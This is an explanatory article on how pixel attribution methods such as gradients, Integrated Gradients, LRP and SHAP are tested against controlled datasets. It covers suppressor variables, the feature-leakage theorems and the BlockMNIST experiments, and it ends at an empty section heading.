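# Feature importance and feature sensitivity: controlled datasets for testing pixel attribution methods

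## What pixel attribution methods measure, and how sensitivity differs from importance

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". It computes a number for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. A pixel attribution method takes such a network, an image and a class, and gives each pixel a score for its role in the network's output. Displayed as a heat map over the image, these scores form an attribution map, or saliency map, which is bright where the scores are high. Engineers use attribution maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

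Many pixel attribution methods start from sensitivity, which is how much the model's output would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. Importance is the role a pixel actually has in a decision. A pixel that played no part in the decision can have high sensitivity, and a pixel that determined the decision can have low sensitivity, so the bright pixels in an attribution map are not necessarily the ones that decided the classification. To test attribution maps, researchers have built datasets and networks in which they know the deciding pixels in advance, and have checked the maps against them.

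### The methods

Write S(x) for the class score of an image x, and xᵢ for the value of its pixel i. The input gradient is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. It is the basic measure of sensitivity, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. (A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually merge the three derivatives into one number, for instance by adding up their sizes.)

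Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved in small steps between two images that people cannot tell apart, and the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. SmoothGrad reduces the noise in the map by adding random noise to n copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps: (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Some later accounts, including the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, average the absolute values instead, which produces a different map because positive and negative derivatives no longer cancel. Both versions still measure sensitivity, averaged over a small neighbourhood of the image.

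Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. This comes from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is exactly the amount the feature adds to the output. One drawback is that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball scores 0, however well the network recognises the ball.

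Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image with a baseline x′, a reference image that stands for the absence of information. For photographs the usual baseline is an all-black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

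(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation change the backward pass. Most image networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) explain in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards any negative value that reaches a ReLU on the way back. Its maps are sharp but can miss pixels that count against the class.

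Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In its simplest rule, each unit i receives from each unit j above it a share proportional to what it fed into j:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here R is the relevance of a unit and zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. LRP is a family of rules, so a test result for "LRP" means little without the name of the rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved the same for the widely used ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Variants that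 keep only the positive terms zᵢⱼ, or that switch rules between layers, do not reduce to gradient times input.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale, highlighting regions of an image rather than individual pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image certain learned patterns occur. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each value in the map, averaged over the grid. It then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), which keeps only positive values, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

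The remaining methods, in their basic forms, need only the network's outputs. Occlusion covers a patch of the image with grey or zeros and records the drop in the class score, S(x) − S(x with the patch covered). The map depends on the patch size, and in an example from Ancona and colleagues it concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. LIME switches random groups of pixels off, records the class score for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. When features are added to a baseline one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

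### A sensitive input that contributes nothing

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, separate sensitivity from contribution with a function of two inputs:

Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂)

At the point (0, 0), the output is sin(0) + cos(0) = 1. The derivative with respect to X₁ is cos(0) = 1, and the derivative with respect to X₂ is −sin(0) = 0. A gradient map would therefore mark X₁, the input the output is sensitive to, and leave X₂ blank. But the X₂ term contributes the entire output, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1.

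The contributions in this example also depend on the point of comparison. Gradient times input gives both inputs a score of 0 because both have the value 0, so it leaves the output of 1 unexplained. Integrated Gradients does the same with the baseline (0, 0), because the input and the baseline are then identical and there is no difference to attribute. With the baseline (0, π/2), where the output is 0, Integrated Gradients returns 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, which matches the contributions above. The statement "X₂ contributes 1" therefore implies a comparison with a state in which the cosine term is absent.

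Sensitivity, measured by a derivative, has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that grow over ten years into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have supplied $105,000 of the $115,000 total and the second $10,000. The first investment contributed more even though the total is more sensitive to the second, and both rankings are correct. Gradients are the right tool for finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction, which is how attackers construct images that fool a classifier, but a gradient map can mislead someone who reads it as an account of what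 produced the prediction.

### Saturation

The cosine has a zero derivative at (0, 0) because the input is at a peak. In neural networks, a zero derivative more often comes from saturation, where the output has reached its maximum and stays flat over a range of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is constant after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 produces the entire output of 1. SmoothGrad doesn't fix this if the noise is small compared with the flat range, because nearly all of the noisy copies of the input also fall within it.

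With two inputs, saturation can make occlusion fail as well as gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs set to 1. Both derivatives are 0. Changing either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input suffices, so occluding one input at a time also gives each a score of 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1/2, because the derivatives are 1 on the first half of the straight path from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second. Each input's Shapley value is also 1/2, the average over the two orders of adding them, because the first input added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing.

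Real classifiers saturate as well. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from the ImageNet dataset from zero to normal and recorded the class score of GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier. The score flattened for every photograph, and for most of them it flattened by a fifth of normal brightness. The scores fed into the network's final step, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, flattened too, so that step alone does not explain the effect.

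One of their photographs shows a camera, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera and above it. The researchers blacked out parts of those areas, and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the blacked-out areas were irrelevant and that the gradient had marked the wrong pixels. That is probably right for this photograph, but it doesn't follow from the experiment alone. As the two-input network shows, when two pieces of evidence are each sufficient, removing one changes nothing even though it was part of the evidence. The experiment establishes only that the network did not need the blacked-out areas as long as the camera was visible.

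### Three meanings of importance

The examples so far treat importance as contribution to one output, relative to a baseline. Even under this narrow definition, more than one answer can be correct. For the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each input if the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0). The model and prediction are the same in both cases, but in the second, x₁ gets no credit because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Two methods can also give different answers with the same baseline. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

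Other researchers mean something different by importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical association with the label. In a linear model, the influential features are those with non-zero coefficients. The paper gives no exact definition for complex models, but the same idea applies, in that a pixel has influence if changing it can change the output for this image or another. Association is defined without reference to the model. A pixel is associated with the label if knowing the pixel's value changes the probabilities of the classes, that is, if p(xᵢ, y) ≠ p(xᵢ)p(y) for some pixel value xᵢ and label y.

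Wilming and colleagues argue that a method should mark only pixels associated with the label, because people assume that highlighted pixels are. If a map highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, a neurologist will take the region to be a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. Wilming and colleagues offer association as a minimum requirement, and do not ask a method to mark every associated pixel. Association would fail as a complete definition of importance. Suppose that two pixels are each black or white at random, and the label records whether they match. Neither pixel on its own is associated with the label, yet together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly argues that measures that evaluate features one at a time are not enough.

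The three meanings often agree, but it is easy to find pixels on which they do not.

| Pixel | Contribution to this output | Influence on the model | Association with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black pixel on a black ball that the network recognises by its colour, with an all-black baseline | No: the pixel equals the baseline | Yes | Yes |
| A background pixel that reflects only the lighting, which the network uses to correct the brightness of the object | Yes, if it differs from the baseline | Yes | No |
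| A pixel in a corner mark that appears in only one class of images, in a network whose output does not depend on that corner | No | No | Yes |

The lighting pixel is a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label on its own but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject as possible suppressors in photographs. Marking the lighting pixel counts as an error if importance is defined by association, but as a success if it is defined by influence. Some published disagreements about which methods work result from researchers using different definitions.

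The input gradient does not exactly match any of the three columns, but it is closest to influence. A non-zero gradient proves that the pixel can affect the output, but a pixel with zero gradient at one image may still affect the output for other inputs.

### Why ordinary photographs cannot settle which map is right

Looking at a method's maps is not always enough to judge it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* compares maps for VGG-16, another classifier trained on ImageNet. The network labels a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The input gradient and SmoothGrad mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book, which looks absurd. For a bowl of ramen, SmoothGrad marks eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Nobody can say which of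 these two maps is correct, because nobody knows whether the network recognised the soup bowl by its rim or by the combination of eggs and chopsticks.

When a map looks strange, the method may have misrepresented what the network did, or the network may actually rely on something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the image, so they turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness. Ancona and colleagues point out that judging maps by eye is also biased, because people prefer maps that match their expectations and so penalise a method that accurately shows a network doing something unexpected.

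Boxes that people draw around objects in photographs can't establish whether an attribution is correct, because the surroundings may be legitimate evidence. For example, Integrated Gradients marks part of the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and the leaf may well have helped the network identify the butterfly. Comparing methods can't replace a known answer either, because methods that share a flaw will agree, and methods that use different baselines can disagree without any of them being wrong. Researchers have also tried removing the marked pixels, with or without retraining the network, but these tests have their own problems.

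A controlled dataset needs one region that is known to determine the label and another that is known not to, which photographs lack. Anyone can then verify whether an attribution map is wrong. The test also needs evidence that the trained network uses the determining region, because the dataset's designer knows how the labels were assigned but not what the network learned. Without that evidence, a map that highlights the other region could reflect either an error in the attribution method or what the network actually uses.

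Mamalakis and colleagues met the last requirement by training a highly accurate network. They drew images of 65 × 65 pixels containing square and circular frames, and trained the network to classify each image by which shape covers more area. Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a square frame counts towards "squares", each pixel of a circular frame counts against it, and the background counts for nothing. They used 450,000 training images, far more than a practical project would have, so that the network would learn the rule almost perfectly. It classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly. They argue that at this accuracy, most of the remaining difference between an attribution map and the known answer comes from the attribution method.

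High accuracy is good evidence that a network uses a particular rule when only that rule solves the task. It is much weaker evidence when the images contain two clues that each reveal the label, since a network could reach 100% with either. The experimenter then has to change one clue while holding the other fixed to see which one the predictions depend on.

### Scoring a map against a known answer

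Once the deciding pixels are known, researchers record them as a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels a correct map should mark. They commonly use three measures of how well a map fits this mask.

- **Share of attribution inside the mask:** the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image. A map with the same score everywhere gets the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so a share of 0.3 is poor for a mask that covers a third of the image and good for one that covers a hundredth.
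- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the experimenter picks a threshold and treats every pixel above it as marked. IoU is the number of pixels that are both marked and in the mask, divided by the number that are marked, in the mask or both. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the threshold.
- **Area under the ROC curve (AUROC):** the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold is necessary.

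These measures can rank the same two maps differently. For example, an image might have 100 pixels, 10 of them inside the mask. Map A gives a score of 1 to five of the mask's pixels and 0 to all other pixels. Map B gives a score of 1 to all ten of the mask's pixels and to ten pixels outside it, and 0 to the rest. The share of the total score that falls inside the mask is 1 for map A and 0.5 for map B. Both maps have an IoU of 0.5. Map B has the higher AUROC, 0.94 against 0.75, because map A gives five of the mask's pixels a score of 0.

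Whether missed pixels or false positives should be penalized more depends on the mask. If the mask includes every pixel that carries information about the label, but the network needs only some of them, a method can correctly leave the others unmarked. Wilming and colleagues therefore report precision as well as AUROC. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of the pixels outside the mask stay unmarked, then compute precision as the fraction of marked pixels that lie inside the mask. Missed pixels do not lower precision by themselves, but false positive attribution, a high score for an unimportant pixel, does. They also take the absolute value of every score before comparing, so a method is not penalized for marking the right pixels with the wrong sign.

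## Proofs in small models where gradients mark the wrong inputs

Test data with a known answer can be much simpler than images. With two or ten inputs, researchers can write the best possible classifier as a formula and calculate what each attribution method returns for it, so there is no doubt about what the model learned. They have done this for two situations that also occur in photographs. In the first, one input is a suppressor, meaning that it only cancels noise in another input. In the second, the input that decides the label changes position between examples. In both situations, the gradient marks inputs that many people would call unimportant.

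### An input that only cancels noise

Suppose a model has to predict a signal s from two inputs, and that r is a source of noise, independent of s:

x₁ = a₁s + d₁r, x₂ = d₂r, y = s

The example comes from a neuroscience paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). It has two hypothetical measurement channels, x₁, which picks up a brain signal together with the heartbeat, and x₂, which picks up only the heartbeat. In a photograph, x₁ could be a pixel on the object and x₂ a background pixel that reflects only the lighting.

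On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y, because r is independent of s. But a linear model that uses both inputs can remove the noise completely. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁a₁s + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)r

and this equals s when w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂).

With a₁ = 1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the inputs are x₁ = s + 2r and x₂ = r, and the model is x₁ − 2x₂. If s = 1 and r = 3, then x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, and the model correctly returns 7 − 6 = 1. Because the model is linear, its gradient is its weight vector, (1, −2), at every point. The gradient's absolute value is therefore twice as large for the suppressor x₂ as for x₁, the only input that contains the signal.

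The factor of two comes from d₁/d₂, the strength of the noise in x₁ relative to x₂, and has nothing to do with the label. With d₁ = 20 the suppressor would score twenty times as high as x₁, and with d₁ = 0.2 only a fifth as high, so suppressors do not always dominate a gradient map. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the same point geometrically. The weight vector has to cancel the noise, so it changes direction when the noise does, even if the signal stays the same.

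Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives the suppressor a large score. In the example with s = 1 and r = 3, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both assign 7 to the informative input x₁ and −6 to the suppressor x₂. These scores add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires.

The sign of the weight doesn't identify a suppressor either. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in x₁ and the same average in x₂, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and both weights are positive. With these distributions, adding x₂ to x₁ raises the best possible accuracy from about 93% to about 99%.

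### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between backward models, whose weights extract a signal from data, and forward models, whose coefficients describe how the signal shows up in the data. The forward coefficients, here (a₁, 0), show where the signal is present. A backward model is enough for a brain-computer interface, where only the accuracy of the output matters. But a surgeon who assumed that the largest weights marked the site of a brain function could cut the wrong tissue.

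For linear models, Haufe and colleagues give a way to get from one to the other: multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. They call the result the activation pattern. If s and r both have a variance of 1, then x₁ = s + 2r has a variance of 5, x₂ = r has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 2. Multiplying by the weights (1, −2) gives:

- for x₁: 5 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 1
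- for x₂: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0

The suppressor drops out. This is no accident of the numbers, because each entry of the product is the covariance between an input and the model's output. The output is s, and x₂ contains only r, so their covariance is zero whatever the variances. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which is 1 here.)

Neuroscientists still use the transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, because raw weights can highlight sources without any relevant signal.

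An activation pattern describes the whole dataset and is the same for every example, so it cannot explain a particular prediction. It can also mark an input that the model ignores. If a third input x₃ is an exact copy of s but the model remains x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (1, −2, 0) and the activation pattern is (1, 0, 1). The activation pattern is therefore better for locating information about the label, while the gradient is better for finding what the model responds to.

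### Which methods mark the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes many methods on a slightly more realistic version of the problem. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, is y plus noise, and the second, x₂, is only noise. The two noise terms follow a joint Gaussian distribution with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. Because the correlation is usually imperfect, x₂ can reduce the noise in x₁ but not eliminate it.

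For these data the classifier with the lowest possible error rate is linear:

f(x) = α(x₁ − kx₂), with k = cσ₁/σ₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²)

It uses x₂ whenever c is not zero. The table shows the score that each method then gives to x₂.

| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | −αk |
| LIME | roughly proportional to −αk |
| Integrated Gradients with baseline x′ | −αk(x₂ − x′₂) |
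| SHAP, treating the inputs as independent | −αkx₂ |
| SHAP, taking the correlation into account | ½α(c²h(x₁) − kx₂), where h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its value |
| Pixel flipping: rise in squared error when the weight of x₂ is set to zero | α²c²σ₁² |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling x₂ across examples | 2α²c²σ₁² |
| Activation pattern, PatternAttribution, FIRM, marginal plots | 0 |

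For Integrated Gradients, the table gives the standard result for a linear model, which is the weight times the distance from the baseline. The paper gives a different formula but reaches the same conclusion. SmoothGrad belongs in the first row because averaging a constant gradient leaves it unchanged. Gradient times input, the simplest LRP rule and occlusion with zeros all give −αkx₂.

Researchers also often use pixel flipping to judge other attribution methods. They assume that a good map marks features whose removal hurts the model, and by that standard a map that marks the suppressor counts as good.

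The methods in the last row all use statistics of the data as well as the model. A marginal plot shows the average output among examples that share a value of x₂, and FIRM measures how much this average varies. Among examples with a given x₂, the average of x₁ is kx₂, so the average output is α(kx₂ − kx₂) = 0 for every x₂. PatternAttribution, which *Learning how to explain neural networks* introduced, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the forward model, which is zero for x₂. It is related to LRP and works here because its reference point is an estimate of the noise. Methods in the same family can mark the suppressor when they use other reference points.

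SHAP still gives x₂ a score when it accounts for the correlation, because a Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can be added. Adding x₂ first doesn't change the expected output, but adding it after x₁ does, because x₂ then shows how much of x₁ is noise. x₂'s score is half of that change. To score a suppressor at zero, a method has to evaluate it alone. But such a method also misses the two pixels whose match or mismatch determines the label, which is a much worse mistake than giving a suppressor a score.

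Shapley values can also depend on how researchers fit the models. One variant divides R², the share of the variation in the label that a model accounts for, among the inputs. Wilming and colleagues found that x₂ gets a score of zero if all the R² values come from a single two-input model, but a non-zero score if a new model is fitted for each subset of inputs.

These results all assume two inputs, Gaussian noise, an optimal linear classifier and a suppressor that is independent of the label. Real suppressors will often contain a little of the signal, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score is then unclear. Whether a non-zero score is an error also depends on how importance is defined, and researchers still disagree about this for image benchmarks that contain suppressors.

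### A signal that changes place

The suppressor is irrelevant to the label in every example. In photographs, a more common problem is that a region matters in some images and not in others, because the object's position varies. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) proved a theorem about this case in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. The theorem uses a simplified version of the BlockMNIST images from their experiments, which pair a digit with an uninformative patch.

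Each example consists of d blocks of numbers, where d is even. A coin toss determines the label y, which is 1 or −1, and a block j is picked at random from the first d/2. Block j contains yu + ηgⱼ, where u is a fixed pattern of length 1 and ηgⱼ is noise. Every other block i contains only noise, ηgᵢ. The vectors g are random with a length of at most 1, and η sets the strength of the noise. The signal yu therefore appears only in the first half of the example.

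The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs:

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ ReLU(rₖ · x + bₖ)

Training adjusts both layers, and the number of hidden units goes to infinity. This limit makes the outcome of training easier to describe, because Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach had shown that if gradient descent converges there, the result is a max-margin classifier. The margin of an example is y × f(x), which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly and grows with the strength of the output. Among all networks with the same total size of weights, a max-margin classifier is one whose smallest margin on the data is as large as possible.

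Shah and colleagues proved that if η < 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every example, has the same non-zero length on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. They state this for the gradient of the training loss, which differs from the gradient of f only by a factor common to all inputs, so the map looks the same. The gradient separates blocks that can contain the signal from blocks that cannot, but it does not show which block contains the signal in a given example. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one example marks places where the deciding feature appears in other examples.

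The proof constructs the classifier explicitly, and it needs only two kinds of hidden unit. Let t be the sum, over the first d/2 blocks, of how strongly each block matches the pattern u. Then f(x) is proportional to

ReLU(t + β) − ReLU(−t + β), with β = 1 − ηd/2

The noise condition keeps the combined noise in t below 1/20, so t always has the sign of the label. The network adds up the evidence from all the possible positions, regardless of where it came from. Since the blocks affect the output only through their sum, the derivative is the same for each of them.

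### Ten inputs, worked by hand

Shah and colleagues also tried the smallest interesting case, with ten blocks of one number each, u = 1 and no noise. An example is then a row of ten numbers, nine of which are 0. The remaining number is 1 or −1, it is in one of the first five positions, and its sign is the label. On these examples the classifier from the proof reduces to

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/√24

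In the example with a 1 in the third position, the derivative is 1/√24, or about 0.2, for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the other five. (Without noise, one of the ReLUs is exactly at its kink, where the derivative depends on convention, but the five derivatives are equal under any convention.) The third input determined the label, but it has only a fifth of the total gradient, and the rest is on inputs whose value is 0.

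The gradient map is still better than guessing. Its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance, and a uniform map would put only a tenth of the total score on the third input. The gradient map excludes the five positions that never matter, but it contains no information about this particular example.

Gradient times input gets the example right. The third input scores 1/√24, and every other input scores 0 because its value is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same answer. But this success depends on encoding empty positions as 0. Suppose someone adds 1 to all ten inputs and adjusts the network's biases to keep its outputs the same. An empty position now has the value 1, and a signal of −1 becomes 0. For an example with label −1 and the signal in third place, gradient times input now gives the third input a score of 0 and the other four possible positions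 1/√24 each, so all the attribution falls on empty positions.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated this dependence on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with one network for pixel values from 0 to 1 and an equivalent one for values from −1 to 0. The plain gradient produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different ones. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black shifts along with the data. For the ten inputs, a baseline of all ones likewise gives the third input all the credit again. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing what an empty position looks like, which is easy here but much harder in a photograph, where the places without the object contain other things.

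A network can classify every example correctly without leaking. A ReLU network could give each of the five positions its own pair of hidden units, with thresholds that keep them off unless the input there is larger than 1/3 or smaller than −1/3. Only the pair at the signal's position would then be active, and the gradient would mark that position alone. Standard training disfavours this network because its margin is about 0.03, compared with 0.20 for a summing network with the same total size of weights. The margin is smaller because the separate units have to share the weight that the summing network concentrates on one pair.

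Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to fool it, changes this preference. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.35, the summing network fails because lowering all five inputs by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75. The network with thresholds still gets the example right, because four small changes barely exceed the threshold. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units, using either standard or adversarial training, and all reached 100% accuracy. After standard training, the gradient was spread evenly over the five possible positions, but after adversarial training with perturbations of 0.35, it clearly marked the one with the signal. They proved that the gradient of the network with thresholds marks only the signal, but it is a conjecture that adversarial training leads to this network.

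### Correct sensitivities, wrong readings

The gradient measures sensitivity correctly in both examples. In the model x₁ − 2x₂, raising x₂ by 0.1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 0.2. In the ten-input network, putting 0.1 into an empty position among the first five raises the score by about 0.02. The smallest change that flips a decision of the two-input model moves x₂ twice as far as x₁, in line with the gradient. The mistake is to treat the gradient as a measure of which inputs carry the signal or which ones produced this output. Shah and colleagues concede that it seems natural in hindsight for gradients to reflect changes that could be made to an image, but they object that people use attribution maps to find the parts of the given image that mattered.

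The two readings are wrong under different definitions of importance. The suppressor, like the lighting pixel, is not associated with the label. The empty positions in the ten-input example influence the model and are associated with the label, since a 1 in any of them would reveal the label, but they contribute nothing to this output relative to a baseline of zeros.

This is why fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Gradient times input works in the ten-input example but gives the suppressor a score of −6 in the suppressor example above. The activation pattern removes the suppressor but leaks in the ten-input example just as the gradient does, because each of the five possible positions has the same covariance with the output.

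### From existence to training

Shah and colleagues' theorem guarantees that one max-margin classifier with leaking gradients exists, but does not rule out others whose gradients behave differently. It applies to an infinitely wide network at the end of training and assumes that training converges. Their experiment with 10,000 hidden units suggests that ordinary training does find the leaking solution, at least for ten inputs.

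Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied a training setup closer to what practitioners use, though with different data. Their examples form clusters with mutually perpendicular centres and Gaussian noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The network has a finite number of ReLUs in one hidden layer, small initial weights and a fixed output layer. They proved that after a finite number of steps, gradient descent very probably produces a nearly perfect classifier in which each hidden unit's weights are close to an evenly weighted sum of all the cluster centres in one class.

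The paper is about why networks are easy to fool and does not discuss attribution, but its result also applies to gradient maps. For an example from one cluster, the gradient points towards the centres of all the clusters in its class. If each cluster consisted of images with a different bright region, the gradient map would mark all of those regions in every image of the class. The proof requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which no real dataset would satisfy. However, Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with 10 clusters and only 3,072 inputs.

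They also proved that the averaging disappears when the labels identify the cluster instead of just the class. Each hidden unit then learns a single centre, and the gradient of a cluster's score points towards that cluster alone. At least in this model, the amount of leakage in a gradient map depends on how finely the labels divide the data.

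## BlockMNIST images, which pair a digit with an uninformative patch

Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset to test whether image classifiers show the same feature leakage as the small networks in their theorem. Each image has two 28 × 28-pixel blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the label. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, which looks the same in both classes and so carries no information about the label. The order of the blocks is random, and each is equally likely to be on top.

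The design imitates two properties of photographs. An object's position varies between photographs, so the digit is at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. Objects also share edges and other simple patterns with their surroundings, so the null block contains lines. The lines also make the test harder, because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would always score a blank block 0.

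An attribution method that marks the null block as important is wrong only if importance means contribution to the output for that image. Like the empty positions in the ten-input example, the block's pixels can influence the network, and many are associated with the label because the digit appears there in other images.

### What the networks used and what their gradients marked

Shah and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives input from all units of the layer below. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images, with standard and with adversarial training. When Shah and colleagues set all pixels of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image, so the networks did not need the block to pick the right class. This check is weaker evidence about the class scores, which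 can change a good deal before the prediction does.

The input gradients of both networks marked the digit and the null block after standard training, but only the digit after adversarial training. During adversarial training, the attacker could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP. To measure leakage, Shah and colleagues took the highest-scoring pixels of each map and computed the fraction that lay in the null block. A random map would give one half. The fraction was much higher for standard networks than for adversarially trained ones, whether they counted few pixels or many.

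A control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, has the same two blocks, but the digit is always on top. On this dataset, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit but not the square. The square is identical in both datasets, so this result rules out the idea that gradients highlight every part of an image that has edges. The datasets differ because the digit in BlockMNIST can appear in either position.

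Networks that scored 100% on BlockMNIST-Top were right only about 55% of the time when Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom block. Although convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, they can learn absolute positions from effects at the border of the image. These networks had learned to ignore most of what appeared in the bottom block, so their gradients there were small.

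Shah and colleagues found the same pattern whether the classes were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten digits. The ten labels identify the digit but not its position, so the finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' proof that averaging disappears when the labels identify the cluster.

They also considered whether gradient maps might be left over from a network's random starting weights. Those weights explain little, because on four ordinary image datasets the derivatives after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

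### Other attribution methods

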